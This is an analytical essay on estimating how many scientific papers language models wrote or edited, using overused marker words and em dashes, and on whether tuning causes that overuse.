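If GPT-3.5 rarely used em dashes, papers written or edited with it in 2023 could contain "delves" without having more em dashes than earlier papers. Em dashes should have become more common only after authors switched to models such as GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. This prediction depends on Goedecke's claim about GPT-3.5, and he doesn't describe in his post how he compared the models.

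The corpora do show the delay. "Delve" became about four times as common in PubMed between 2022 and 2023, but the share of medRxiv Discussions with an em dash rose only from 4.00 to 4.42 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That share almost doubled in 2024, when "delve" began to fall in arXiv abstracts, and more than doubled in 2025.

Czuma attributes the delay to medical researchers adopting chatbots slowly and to the tools becoming good enough to trust with a paper. Both may have contributed, but they would have delayed chatbot words as well as em dashes, and "delve" was already spreading through medical papers in 2023. Some authors must have been using chatbots that left "delve" in their text but few em dashes. A change in the models explains the later rise of em dashes better than slow adoption does.

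Czuma found that three common chatbot words, including "underscore", began to increase in the same congressional press releases in 2023 and 2024, before the jump in em dashes. On the web, too, Pew Research Center found that most of the increase in the chatbot words it tracked came in 2023, while em dashes did not pass their early 2023 rate until 2025.

However, the timing of the increase in Congress doesn't closely match the release of GPT-4o. Unspaced em dashes rose from 0.130 per 1,000 characters in the last quarter of 2024 to 0.193 in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.241 in the second. GPT-4o had been available for more than half a year by then. Offices may have been slow to use it, or staff who arrived with the new Congress may have already been using chatbots.

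Unlike "delve", the em dash kept spreading after it became notorious. According to 99% Invisible, people noticed ChatGPT's habit around 2024, and younger internet users began calling the mark the "ChatGPT hyphen". Many authors evidently left it in. In an experiment in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people who edited a language model's drafts to suit their own style removed only 23 percent of the 254 em dashes. None of the drafts contained "delve".

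The rise may now be levelling off in medical preprints. On medRxiv, 23.5 percent of Discussion sections contained an em dash in the third quarter of 2025, compared with 20.9 percent in the first four months of 2026. A few months is too short a period to tell whether this is more than a temporary dip. Authors switching to OpenAI's newer models would produce such a decline even if they weren't deleting em dashes themselves.

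## How much of the rise comes from text that models wrote or edited?

In 2024, "delves" appeared in about 28 times as many PubMed abstracts as expected from its earlier trend, so about 27 of every 28 abstracts that contained it were above the expected number. This excess share is 1 − 1/r, where r is a word's observed frequency divided by its expected frequency. It is about 96 percent for "delves", 93 percent for "underscores" and 91 percent for "showcasing". Common words have ratios closer to 1, so their excess shares are much smaller. For example, a word with r = 1.5 has an excess share of one third.

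Some of the excess may come from people who picked up the word from chatbot prose, or from changes unrelated to chatbots, rather than from text that models wrote or edited.

### Why one word can't reveal the model share

Suppose that human writing stayed on trend, so that a share q of the documents people wrote unaided contains the word. Model-processed documents contain it m times as often, where m is the overuse factor. If the model share is α, the observed frequency p is

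p = (1 − α) · q + α · m · q

and dividing by q gives

r = 1 + α(m − 1)

For "delves", α(m − 1) must therefore equal 27. That makes m about 201 if models processed 13.5 percent of the abstracts, and about 91 if they processed 30 percent. Both pairs of values fit the count equally well, because the count determines only the product α(m − 1).

"Delve" can have an overuse factor of 201 and still be rare in text that models processed. Liberman found some form of the word in only about 6 of every 1,000 PubMed records from 2024. If models processed 13.5 percent of all those records, fewer than 5 percent of the processed ones can contain it.

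Experiments are of limited help in estimating m, the overuse factor, for published papers. In Juzek and Ward's test, ChatGPT-3.5 used "delves" 183 times per million words, about 870 times the rate in PubMed abstracts from 2020. The actual rate in PubMed abstracts grew by a factor of 68 between 2020 and 2024, so the formula gives a model share of only about 8 percent. This is well below other estimates, probably because ChatGPT wrote the test abstracts itself, from summaries. Authors who only ask it to polish a draft probably get fewer new words, and some of them delete "delves" afterwards, so the overuse factor should be lower in published papers than in the experiment.

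### A lower bound from many words

Kobak and colleagues estimated the minimum share of abstracts that models wrote or edited, without knowing how often models add a given word. Each abstract a model processes can add at most one to the number of abstracts that contain the word. In 2024, the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. If human use stayed on trend, models must have processed at least 5.2 percent of that year's abstracts.

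A group of words gives a higher minimum than a single word does. The team measured the share of abstracts that contained at least one word from the group, counting each abstract only once, and subtracted the share expected from the earlier trend. They called this gap Δ.

The paper's lower bound of 13.5 percent is the average of the gaps for two groups of words from its list of excess style words. The first group contains all words below a certain frequency. Of the cut-offs tried, the one that gave the largest gap, 13.6 points, included the 291 words that appeared in fewer than 2 percent of abstracts. The second group contains common words picked by hand to make the gap as large as possible: "across", "additionally", "comprehensive", "crucial", "enhancing", "exhibited", "insights", "notably", "particularly" and "within". Its gap was 13.4 points.

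Kobak and colleagues regard the results as independent because the groups share no words. But both results come from the same abstracts and the same two baseline years, and the team chose both groups to maximise the gap. The agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on a few notorious words, but it doesn't show that 13.5 percent is close to the true share.

The true share of abstracts processed by a model could be much higher, because some processed abstracts contain none of the words and others would have contained one anyway. If 40 percent of unaided abstracts and 80 percent of processed ones contain a word from the group, processing 100 abstracts adds 40 to the number that contain one. A gap of 13.5 points would then mean that models processed about 34 percent of abstracts.

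The lower bound fails if people picked up the words from chatbots and used them in their own writing. Suppose nobody used a chatbot to write abstracts, but authors had read so much chatbot prose that the share of abstracts with at least one of the words rose from 40 to 53.5 percent. The gap would still be 13.5 points, but models would have written or edited none of the abstracts. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this borrowing from direct use, and suppose that borrowing has a much smaller and slower effect.

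They also calculated the gap for parts of PubMed. It was about 5 percent for papers from the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20 percent for papers from China, South Korea and Taiwan. It was 7 percent for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* together and 25 percent for the journal *Sensors*. The highest value they report for one field in one country was 41 percent, for computation papers from China.

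These differences may partly reflect how authors use chatbots rather than how many do. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may be better at noticing and removing unnatural words, and they note that journals with slow review had published fewer papers written since ChatGPT's release. They therefore argue that the true share across PubMed may be closer to the highest values, above 30 percent. That is possible, but Chinese computer scientists may simply use chatbots more than British physicians do.

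### Counting the papers without any of the words

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) tightened the bound in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. They analysed 1,194,287 open-access papers from 2017 to 2025 in PubMed Central, using the same 379 style words, and replaced the two-year baseline with a straight line fitted to 2018–2022.

Let P be the observed share of papers with at least one word from a group, Q the expected share, and L the share among model-processed papers. If human writing stayed on trend, then

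P = (1 − α) · Q + α · L

so α = (P − Q) / (L − Q)

L is unknown, but it can't exceed 1. Replacing it with 1 makes the result as small as it can be:

α ≥ (P − Q) / (1 − Q)

In December 2025, for example, 50 percent of abstracts contained "these", compared with an expected 33 percent. Subtracting the two gives a minimum of 17 percent, and the new formula gives 25 percent (0.17/0.67).

The bound is close to the true share if nearly every paper that a model processed contains at least one of the words, because almost all papers with none of them were then written without a model's help. For example, if 20 percent of papers would contain none of the words without models, but only 5 percent do, then three quarters of those papers are missing. This suggests that models processed about three quarters of all papers.

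The estimate depends heavily on which words are counted. For abstracts from December 2025, the 200 rarest words gave a minimum of only 11 percent, while the group that Holzwarth and colleagues chose gave 68 percent. They tried groups of different sizes, discarded those with large statistical errors, and took the highest remaining value as their estimate. Because long sections give a chatbot more chances to use a marker word, they also repeated the analysis with random passages of 255 words.

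| Part of the paper | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 | December 2025, 255-word passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 31% | 53% | 68% | 67% |
| Methods | 29% | 46% | 54% | 32% |
| Discussion | 43% | 68% | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper without abstract | 52% | 77% | 89% | 40% |

The 89 percent is the estimated share of papers in which a model wrote or edited something, not the share of text that models wrote. A random passage showed signs of model writing or editing in only about 40 percent of papers, although these are harder to detect with the word list in a short passage.

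Holzwarth and colleagues tested the method on simulated papers with a known model share, and its error was always under 2 percentage points. But they supplied the simulated human word frequencies instead of extrapolating them from earlier years. The test therefore shows that the formula works when the expected frequency is right, but nobody can check whether it is right for 2025.

A small general change in human writing could matter more here than it does for "delves". To compare countries, Holzwarth and colleagues used a fixed group of 251 words, and 17 percent of papers from 2022 contained none of them. If the words occurred independently and people began using each of them 10 percent more often, the share of papers without any would fall to about 14 percent. The formula would then give a model share of 16 percent even if nobody used a chatbot. Using these words, they estimated a model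 share of 68 percent for 2025. For human writing alone to produce that figure, people would have to use each word about 60 percent more often than expected, which is a large change for three years but far smaller than the 28-fold increase in "delves".

The new formula also changes the comparison between countries. From 2022 to 2025, the share of papers with at least one of the 251 words rose from 91 to 95 percent in the United Kingdom and from 72 to 96 percent in South Korea. The increase was six times as large in South Korea, partly because the British share was already so high that it could not rise much further. The estimated model share is only about three times as large, at 85 percent in South Korea and 28 percent in the United Kingdom. The British estimate is quite uncertain. It is 29 percent if the expected share of papers with one of the words is 93 percent, but 17 percent if the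 expected share is 94 percent.

Surveys are a rough check on these estimates. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70 percent of respondents used language models for writing assistance, close to their estimate that 77 percent of full papers that year were model-processed. In a spring 2024 survey of 5,229 researchers, only 28 percent said they had used AI to edit a paper and 8 percent to write a first draft, compared with an estimated 52 percent of full papers that year. But surveys count people, and a paper with several authors is model-processed if any of them used a chatbot on it. Some respondents may also not admit to using one.

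### Estimating the mixture

Another method directly measures how a model writes. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treated a collection of papers as a mixture of human and model-processed text, and estimated the proportions that best explain its word frequencies. The study covers 1,121,912 papers from arXiv, bioRxiv (a server for biology preprints) and Nature portfolio journals.

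They first needed examples of model text with the same content as human text. They took paragraphs from papers that predate ChatGPT, had a language model summarise each as an outline, and then had it write a new paragraph from the outline. From the two sets they calculated how likely each word is to appear in a human sentence and in a model's sentence. Multiplying these probabilities over the vocabulary gives H(x), the probability of a sentence x under the human word frequencies, and M(x), its probability under the model's. In a mixture, the probability of the sentence is

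(1 − α) · H(x) + α · M(x)

Liang and colleagues chose the α that makes all the observed sentences together most probable, by maximising

Σ log[(1 − α) · H(xᵢ) + α · M(xᵢ)]

Suppose a single word appears in 1 percent of human sentences, 11 percent of the model's sentences and 3 percent of sentences in new papers. Three percent is a fifth of the way from 1 percent to 11 percent, so α is 20 percent. The full method estimates α from the whole vocabulary at once.

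Liang and colleagues estimated that models wrote or edited 22.5 percent of sentences in computer science abstracts in September 2024, compared with 7.7 percent in mathematics and 8.9 percent in the Nature portfolio. The share of abstracts containing any such sentences should be higher. When they tested the method on known mixtures of human and model text, its estimates were off by less than 3.5 percentage points. But the method also gave 2.4 percent for computer science and 3.4 percent for the Nature portfolio in November 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of that month. Subtracting these false positives lowers the computer science estimate by about a tenth and the Nature portfolio estimate by more than a third.

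The result depends on the examples of model text. If a different prompt made the model use the word from the example in 6 percent of its sentences instead of 11, the same papers would give an α of 40 percent. Holzwarth and colleagues point out such a difference between two published mixture estimates for computer science abstracts from early 2024, which were 35 percent (Geng and Trotta) and 18 percent (an earlier version of the study by Liang and colleagues).

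The prompts also determine what kind of help the method can detect. Liang and colleagues' examples represent authors who give the model notes and let it write the paragraph. When they had a model just proofread abstracts, the estimate rose by only about 1 percentage point. Papers that ChatGPT only proofread would therefore hardly affect their figures, but each could count fully in Holzwarth and colleagues' figures if the proofreading added a marker word.

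Later researchers can inherit these choices. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), a study of peer review, estimated chatbot use in papers and reviews with word frequencies that Liang and colleagues had calculated from computer science abstracts. Its estimates therefore depend on authors and reviewers using a model that writes like the one used to calculate those frequencies. Peer reviewers may also use words differently from people writing abstracts, with or without a chatbot.

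### Comparing real papers with rewritten ones

The data in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* allow a similar estimate for single words. The study compares papers on language technology from 2020 to 2022 with papers from July 2023 to December 2024. It also uses GPT-3.5-turbo to improve 3,000 passages from 2022 papers, with ten prompts based on what colleagues and students said they use for their own writing. Dividing the change in a word's frequency in real papers by the change in the rewritten passages gives the share of text that models processed, if chatbots caused all of the change in real papers and authors used them as the study did.

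The study gives both sets of figures per million words. The frequencies in the original passages are consistent with this, since they are multiples of about 2.04 per million, which is one occurrence per 490,000 words. 3,000 passages of about 163 words would total 490,000 words.

The last two columns below are calculated from the others. One is the change per million words in real papers divided by the change under rewriting. The other is α = (r − 1)/(m − 1), from rearranging the formula for r, with the 2020–2022 frequency as the expected frequency.

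| Word | Real papers, before and after ChatGPT | Passages, original and rewritten | Share from differences | Share from ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| utilize | 222.1 → 454.0 | 257.1 → 1,905.7 | 14% | 16% |
| additionally | 137.2 → 281.0 | 140.8 → 815.9 | 21% | 22% |
| enhance | 126.9 → 403.2 | 197.9 → 1,306.2 | 25% | 39% |
| notably | 33.8 → 100.6 | 36.7 → 269.9 | 29% | 31% |
| employ | 218.3 → 435.5 | 222.4 → 782.9 | 39% | 39% |
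| comprehensive | 51.5 → 175.7 | 104.1 → 379.1 | 45% | 91% |
| thus | 451.1 → 364.2 | 487.7 → 98.9 | 22% | 24% |
| also | 1,752.6 → 1,542.8 | 1,540.7 → 898.3 | 33% | 29% |

The two calculations disagree most for words that were more common in the passages than in whole papers. The passages come mostly from introductions, where authors used "enhance" about one and a half times as often as in papers overall. The share is 25 percent if a chatbot adds "enhance" the same number of times per million words in every section, and 39 percent if it multiplies the word's existing frequency by the same factor in every section. Rewriting passages from all sections would show which assumption is more accurate.

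This doesn't explain why the estimate is 14 or 16 percent from "utilize" but 39 percent from "employ". GPT-3.5-turbo may use "utilize" more often than the newer models that some authors were using by 2024, or authors may change it back to "use". "Employ" may have been spreading anyway, since the calculation doesn't subtract an earlier trend. "Comprehensive" may also have become more common because of changes in subject matter, such as more papers presenting a "comprehensive evaluation" of language models. The study's tables list the words that changed most in real papers, and these are more likely to have had another cause as well.

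If rewriting by one model with these prompts had caused the whole change, every word should give roughly the same estimate of the model share. The estimates differ, so no single figure from the table is reliable. The direction of the changes is stronger evidence that models rewrote some of the text. GPT-3.5-turbo cut "thus" by 80 percent and "also" by 42 percent, and both words became rarer in real papers. An author may well pick up "utilize" from reading chatbot prose, but is less likely to notice and imitate its less frequent use of "also".

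### Was the change already under way?

Many features of scientific writing were changing before ChatGPT. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, tested whether the changes sped up or reversed after November 2022. They analysed the abstracts of 638,937 preprints in artificial intelligence, statistics, quantitative biology and medicine, using an interrupted time series. Like the model that Bekkerman and colleagues fitted to yearly rates, theirs lets the slope change after 2022, but it uses monthly data and also allows for a sudden jump:

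y = β₀ + β₁ · t + β₂ · I + β₃ · T

Here y is the average of a feature, such as the rate of a word, in month t. I is 0 before November 2022 and 1 from then on, so β₂ is the size of the sudden jump. T is the number of months since then, so β₃ is the change in slope.

"Across", "align" and "while" rose faster after 2022 in all four fields, and "thus" and "moreover" shifted downwards. "Delve" showed no significant change in slope, because it rose and then fell. To catch such words, Hubarava and Ineichen also extended the old trend through 2023 and 2024 and measured how far each word's use was from it on average. Words also became longer, and sentence structures became less deeply nested than the earlier trends would predict.

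Hubarava and Ineichen also repeated the test with dates before ChatGPT's release. They often found a change in slope at these dates too, so some of the drift predates ChatGPT. But the change was largest at the real release date in 19 of 20 comparisons. This is good evidence that something unusual began around then, although the comparisons aren't independent, since the same fashions can affect several fields.

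The timing of the rise can't identify its cause, and Hubarava and Ineichen name machine translation, editorial practice and stylistic fashion as other possible causes. Machine translation is only partly a separate explanation, because a paper translated by a language model has still been processed by one. A shift in who publishes is unlikely to explain the rise in marker words. Holzwarth and colleagues found that in 2022, 79 percent of papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers contained at least one of their 251 words, compared with 92 percent of papers from other countries. A larger share of papers from the first group would therefore have made the words rarer.

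### Did people borrow the words?

In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed over a million hours of speech and found a measurable shift towards words that ChatGPT favours. They looked at spontaneous speech, in which people are unlikely to be reading out chatbot text, so the shift suggests that speakers do borrow these words. But the shift may be small, because a collection of that size can reveal very small changes. Writers also have more time than speakers to choose a word, or to avoid one that they know looks suspicious.

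The formula for r shows how much borrowing it would take to matter. Let b be the frequency of a word in unaided writing divided by its expected frequency. Then

r = (1 − α) · b + α · m

Suppose people now use "delves" twice as often as expected in their own writing, and models wrote or edited 13.5 percent of the text. The extra use in people's own writing then equals about 0.87 times the expected frequency, or 3 percent of the total excess, which is 27 times the expected frequency. To account for half the excess, people would have to use the word almost 17 times as often as expected in their own writing. A change of that size within two years is hard to believe, especially for a word that authors began to avoid in 2024.

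For common words, borrowing could matter much more. "These" appeared in about 1.5 times as many abstracts as expected in December 2025. If models processed half of the abstracts and people used the word 10 percent more often in the rest, borrowing would account for about a tenth of the excess. If people used it twice as often, borrowing would account for nearly all of it. Authors are unlikely to have doubled their use of such an ordinary word, but a 10 percent increase would be hard to rule out.

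The difference between sections is some evidence against the idea that authors have picked up these words from models and now use them in their own writing. In passages of equal length from December 2025, the estimated model share was 68 percent for the Discussion and 32 percent for the Methods. An author who had picked up the words would probably use them in both. The evidence isn't decisive, because descriptions of laboratory procedures have less need for words like "crucial". A better test would take authors who provably write without chatbots and compare how often they use these words now with how often they used them in their papers from before 2022.

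## Does the overuse begin before or after a model is tuned?

The overuse of style words probably begins during tuning. When researchers have compared a base model with its tuned version, the base model usually wrote more like people, and the tuned version used words like "underscore" far more often. It is less clear whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or preference tuning is responsible. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare the models behind ChatGPT with their base versions, because the company hasn't released those versions.

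### How Juzek and Ward found their 21 words

To find out why ChatGPT overuses certain words, Juzek and Ward first made a list of them. Using 26.7 million PubMed abstracts, they compared each word's rate per million in 2020 with its rate in the first months of 2024. About 7,300 words had become significantly more common. They independently reviewed the words with the largest percentage increases and removed those that a discovery or a world event could explain, such as "omicron" and "metaverse". They kept any word they disagreed about, and continued until they had 50.

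They then checked which of the 50 words ChatGPT-3.5 overuses, using the 9,953 abstracts it had written from summaries of 10,000 real ones. It gave no answer for the rest. A word counted as overused if its rate was significantly higher in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals. The 21 overused words were "advancements", "aligns", "boasts", "comprehending", "delve", "delved", "delves", "delving", "emphasizing", "garnered", "groundbreaking", "intricacies", "intricate", "realm", "showcases", "showcasing", "surpasses", "surpassing", "underscore", "underscores" and "underscoring".

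The list contains 21 forms of 14 words, including four forms of "delve" and three of "underscore". Ranking by percentage favours rare words, so common ones such as "potential" are missing.

The other 29 words had also spread without an obvious reason, but ChatGPT-3.5 turned out not to overuse them. "Mash", for example, had become ten times as common. An unexplained jump is therefore not enough to show that a chatbot was involved.

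### Seven possible causes

Juzek and Ward list seven possible causes: the original training text, the example answers used for fine-tuning, human feedback, the model's architecture, its algorithms, the prompt, and other settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word.

If ChatGPT-3.5 merely reproduced its training text, words like "delves" should be common in that text. OpenAI hasn't published that text, so Juzek and Ward counted the words in four other collections. The table shows some of their counts per million words. The news column comes from a collection that also contains transcripts.

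| Word | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | arXiv abstracts | News | PubMed abstracts | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 183.17 | 23.01 | 3.20 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| intricate | 163.04 | 316.14 | 17.87 | 4.79 | 6.22 | 2.13 |
| advancements | 319.37 | 407.59 | 22.54 | 2.56 | 15.53 | 1.11 |
| underscore | 18.12 | 1,365.08 | 5.17 | 1.53 | 7.91 | 0.72 |
| underscores | 60.39 | 1,048.94 | 4.95 | 1.90 | 4.91 | 0.90 |
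| realm | 10.74 | 54.51 | 11.53 | 9.22 | 2.27 | 8.46 |
| surpasses | 4.03 | 4.24 | 11.16 | 1.14 | 1.04 | 0.40 |
| boasts | 5.37 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 14.11 | 0.16 | 1.48 |

Juzek and Ward conclude that ChatGPT's rates far exceed those in all four collections. This is true of most of the words, but "boasts" is more common in the news collection than in ChatGPT's output, and "realm", "surpasses" and "surpassing" are more common in arXiv abstracts. For these four words, ChatGPT-3.5's rate lies within the range of the four collections, so the original training text alone could explain it.

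For the other words, the comparison makes the training text a less likely cause but doesn't rule it out. A chatbot's training text also includes many other kinds of writing, and "delves" could be common in some of them. But the average rate isn't decisive, because a base model that has learned its training text well should write abstracts with the words that real abstracts contain, however common those words are elsewhere. A better test is to look at what a base model writes.

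Juzek and Ward also searched the International Corpus of English, which has samples of English from many countries, and found no variety in which the words were especially common. But most of the samples contain only about a million words. A word used once per million words would appear about once in such a sample, and a sample from a country that used it three times as often might contain it only three times.

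The GPT-4o-mini column is evidence against the basic architecture as the main cause. Juzek and Ward gave this newer model the same summaries, and it used "underscore" 75 times as often as ChatGPT-3.5 but "delves" only an eighth as often. The three listed forms of "underscore" together made up about one word in 370, or roughly one for every two abstracts. Both models are transformers, the usual design for language models, so their shared design can't explain why they overuse different words. The cause must include something that changed between them, such as the training text, the example answers or the feedback.

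Juzek and Ward did little to test whether the prompt causes the overuse. They compared telling GPT-4o that it was "a world-leading scientist" with telling it that it was "a helpful assistant", using 500 abstracts for each, and noticed no difference. Since both prompts asked for a scientific abstract, the comparison doesn't show whether asking for scientific prose leads the model to overuse the words. But tuned models also overuse certain words in other kinds of text, as described below, so a scientific prompt can't be the whole explanation.

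Sampling settings affect style. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) measured how closely models match human writing on several dimensions of style. On one of them, a version of GPT-3.5-turbo that continues texts did very well at a temperature of 1 but came second to last at a temperature of 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token. A low temperature can therefore make a slight preference much more visible, but it doesn't explain where the preference came from.

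The remaining possible causes are fine-tuning and RLHF. Juzek and Ward compared base and tuned versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models. They also asked people to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words, and the next section covers that experiment.

### Problems with the Llama 2 comparison

Juzek and Ward ran the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on the 10,000 human abstracts and on the ones ChatGPT-3.5 had written. For each set they calculated what they call per-word entropy, which they interpret as how "surprised" the model is by the text. They later repeated the test with two newer models.

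| Model | Human abstracts | ChatGPT abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 1.616 | 1.633 |
| Llama 2, chat | 1.051 | 0.886 |
| Llama 3, base | 1.862 | 1.928 |
| Llama 3, chat | 1.174 | 1.165 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 1.854 | 1.838 |
| Llama 3.1, chat | 1.731 | 1.653 |

The base version of Llama 2 has a slightly higher value for ChatGPT's abstracts than for human ones, while the chat version has a clearly lower value for ChatGPT's. The two versions have the same architecture and differ mainly in tuning, so Juzek and Ward suggest that fine-tuning and RLHF may be important causes of the overuse. They acknowledge, however, that the difference could come from other features of ChatGPT's writing.

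Between the base and chat versions of Llama 2, the average surprise per word fell by 0.18 more for ChatGPT's abstracts than for human abstracts. The 21 overused words are almost certainly too rare to explain that difference. Together they occur about 1,100 times per million words in ChatGPT's abstracts. The usual measure of how surprising a word is to a model is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so a word with a probability of one in a million scores about 14. Even if tuning reduced the score of all 21 words from 14 to 0, the average for the whole text would fall by only 0.015.

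The printed formula is also a problem:

H = −(1/L) · Σ p(xᵢ) · log p(xᵢ)

If xᵢ is the i-th word of the abstract and L is the number of words, the average surprise would be −(1/L) · Σ log p(xᵢ). The printed formula instead multiplies each term by p(xᵢ), which nearly cancels the contribution of improbable words. A word with a probability of 0.001 has a surprise of 6.9 but would add only 0.007 to the sum in the printed formula, so an unexpected "delves" would hardly affect the result.

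However, the values in the table can't have come from the formula read this way. The term −p · log p is at most 0.37 with natural logarithms, or 0.53 with logarithms to base 2, so its average can't be higher than that, but the lowest value in the table is 0.886. If L counts words, splitting them into tokens could raise the result, but reaching 1.616 would take more than three tokens per word, all with probabilities close to the one that maximizes the term.

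Juzek and Ward more likely summed over all the possible tokens at each point, which gives the entropy in the usual sense, but this would need to be checked against their code. Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next word are before that word appears, so it doesn't measure how improbable "delves" itself was. Tuned models tend to concentrate their probability on fewer options, which may be why the chat versions have lower values for human abstracts too.

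The newer models show a smaller effect. Llama 3.1 had a slightly lower value for ChatGPT's abstracts even before tuning. In all three pairs, tuning lowered the value more for ChatGPT's abstracts than for human ones. This is some evidence that tuned models resemble one another, but very weak evidence about particular words.

### Continuing the same abstracts

In their follow-up, Juzek and Ward avoided these problems by counting the words that a base model and its tuned version write. They cut 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 in half and had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 (three billion parameters) continue each first half. They used GPT-4o to remove repetitive passages and comments such as "Certainly, here is ..." from the output. This produced 2.3 million words from the base model and 2.2 million from the tuned one.

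The tuned model used the verb "underscore" 124.9 times per million words, and the base model used it 4.3 times. In real abstracts from 2020, "underscore", "underscores" and "underscoring" together occurred 14.6 times per million. The base model therefore used the verb less than people did, and the tuned model used it about eight times as often as people did. The actual ratio for the tuned model should be somewhat lower, because the human figure leaves out "underscored".

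The pattern holds for many other words. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of them were also more common in the tuned model's output than in the second halves that people wrote. The list includes 28 of the 32 words that earlier studies associated with chatbots.

The exact percentages are less reliable. "Nuanced" had the largest increase, 8,342 percent, from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million. In a text of this size, 0.6 per million is about one occurrence, so a second occurrence would have cut the increase in half. A few words, such as "radar", are on the list because of the subject matter. Several abstracts were about radar, and only the tuned model kept using the word in its continuations.

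These results are the clearest evidence that the overuse of these words begins after the base model is trained. The base and tuned versions had the same architecture and continued the same texts, so neither the architecture nor the texts can explain the difference. Tuning doesn't strengthen every habit associated with chatbots, since in Freeburg's test it made em dashes rarer in another Llama model. The Llama 3.2 comparison can't separate the effects of SFT and preference tuning, because the tuned version had been through both.

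### Beyond scientific abstracts

Reinhart and colleagues made a similar comparison with other kinds of text in *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), using GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and several versions of Llama. Each model received about 500 words of a human text and wrote the next 500, according to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025). The team then measured 66 features of grammar and style, such as how often a text uses the passive. A classifier using these features correctly identified the writer of a text, either a person or one of six models, 66 percent of the time, compared with about 14 percent for random guessing.

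The tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", two to five times as often as people did. They also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalisations (nouns made from verbs, such as "destruction"). The Llama base models were closer to human rates on these features. The journal version, *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025), reports that the differences from human writing don't disappear in larger models.

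In slides for a talk, Reinhart (2025) lists the words that GPT-4o overused most. It used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, "tapestry" 155 times, "intricate" 119 times and "underscore" 107 times. Llama 3 overused different words, including "unease" at 63 times the human rate and "palpable" at 47 times.

A word can have such a high ratio and still be rare in the model's own text, as with "delve". GPT-4o's base version isn't public, so its figures can't be used to tell when it acquired these words. The evidence that tuning is responsible comes from Llama, and in the published summaries that evidence is about grammar rather than words like "tapestry".

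*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* also found that a base model, Llama 3.1, came closest to human English overall. An old OpenAI base model, davinci-002, did very well on a dimension where most other models failed. The paper attributes this to the lack of tuning, but also notes that davinci-002 was the last of the tested models whose training text contained no output from earlier language models. Newer base models could pick up a chatbot style from such output before any tuning. But Llama 3.1 is newer than davinci-002 and still did best, so such output can't have had a large effect on its style.

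### Which stage of tuning?

Some developers publish a copy of the model saved after each training stage, which makes it possible to separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning. If the overuse first appears in the SFT copy, it can't have come from the preference tuning that followed. If it first appears in the copy saved after preference tuning with DPO, the DPO stage must have brought it out.

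In *The One-Word Census*, Tapan Parikh used such copies to study a simple kind of overuse. When he asked 105 models to "pick a word", 46 percent of the answers were "serendipity". He also gave the models 95 prompts like "Name a tree", which got the answer "oak" 95 percent of the time. He then gave the same prompts to the saved copies of two Olmo models and of Tülu 3, an open tuned version of Llama 3.1. The first three rows show how often each copy gave the answer that was most common among the 105 models. The last row shows how often each copy of one Olmo model chose "serendipity" in about 200 attempts.

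| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B, most common answer | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Olmo 3 7B, most common answer | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B, most common answer | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, "serendipity" | 0% | 14% | 7% | 2% |

The Olmo 3.1 base model never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it was the most frequent answer, given in 27 of 198 attempts. DPO and reinforcement learning then made it rarer, so preference tuning clearly didn't introduce the word in this model. The two smaller models never gave it in 50 attempts at any stage. However, 50 attempts could easily miss a word that a model picks 2 or 3 percent of the time.

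The SFT data contain a possible source. "Serendipity" appears in only 395 of 2.15 million examples, but some of those examples show the model using a made-up tool that returns random words, and the tool returns "serendipity" most often, 21 times in all. Parikh points out that this is only a correlation. Training the model again without those examples could test whether they are the cause.

A base model given "Name a tree" may not answer at all, so part of the change from base to SFT is unrelated to favourite words. To get around this, Parikh measured the probability each copy gave to the six or so most common answers in each category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. For Olmo 3.1 32B, SFT didn't raise this figure, but it raised the average share of probability on the most common answer from 44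 to 58 percent.

For answers like "oak", the preference begins in the base model, and SFT strengthens it. The same could happen with a word like "underscore" if the base model ranks it slightly above its synonyms in certain sentences. Counting words in the base model's output wouldn't reveal this preference while the word was still rare. Overuse can therefore begin during tuning even if the original training text influenced which words the model would overuse.

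### A sentence pattern in Mandarin

In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied a pattern in running text, which is closer to the overuse of style words. They counted the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"). Chinese readers associate it with chatbots, much as English readers do "it's not X, it's Y". They gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to five commercial models and to twelve saved copies from five open model families.

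| Source | Uses per 10,000 Chinese characters |
|---|---|
| Human texts | 0.94 |
| Twelve copies of open models | 0 to 1.41, with ten below 0.5 |
| Five commercial models | 2.38 to 8.68 |

The commercial models used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people did, while most of the open copies used it less often than people. The exact ratios are uncertain because the human figure is based on only 38 occurrences, in texts that answer different prompts. But the gap between the commercial models and most of the open ones is far too large to result from these limitations.

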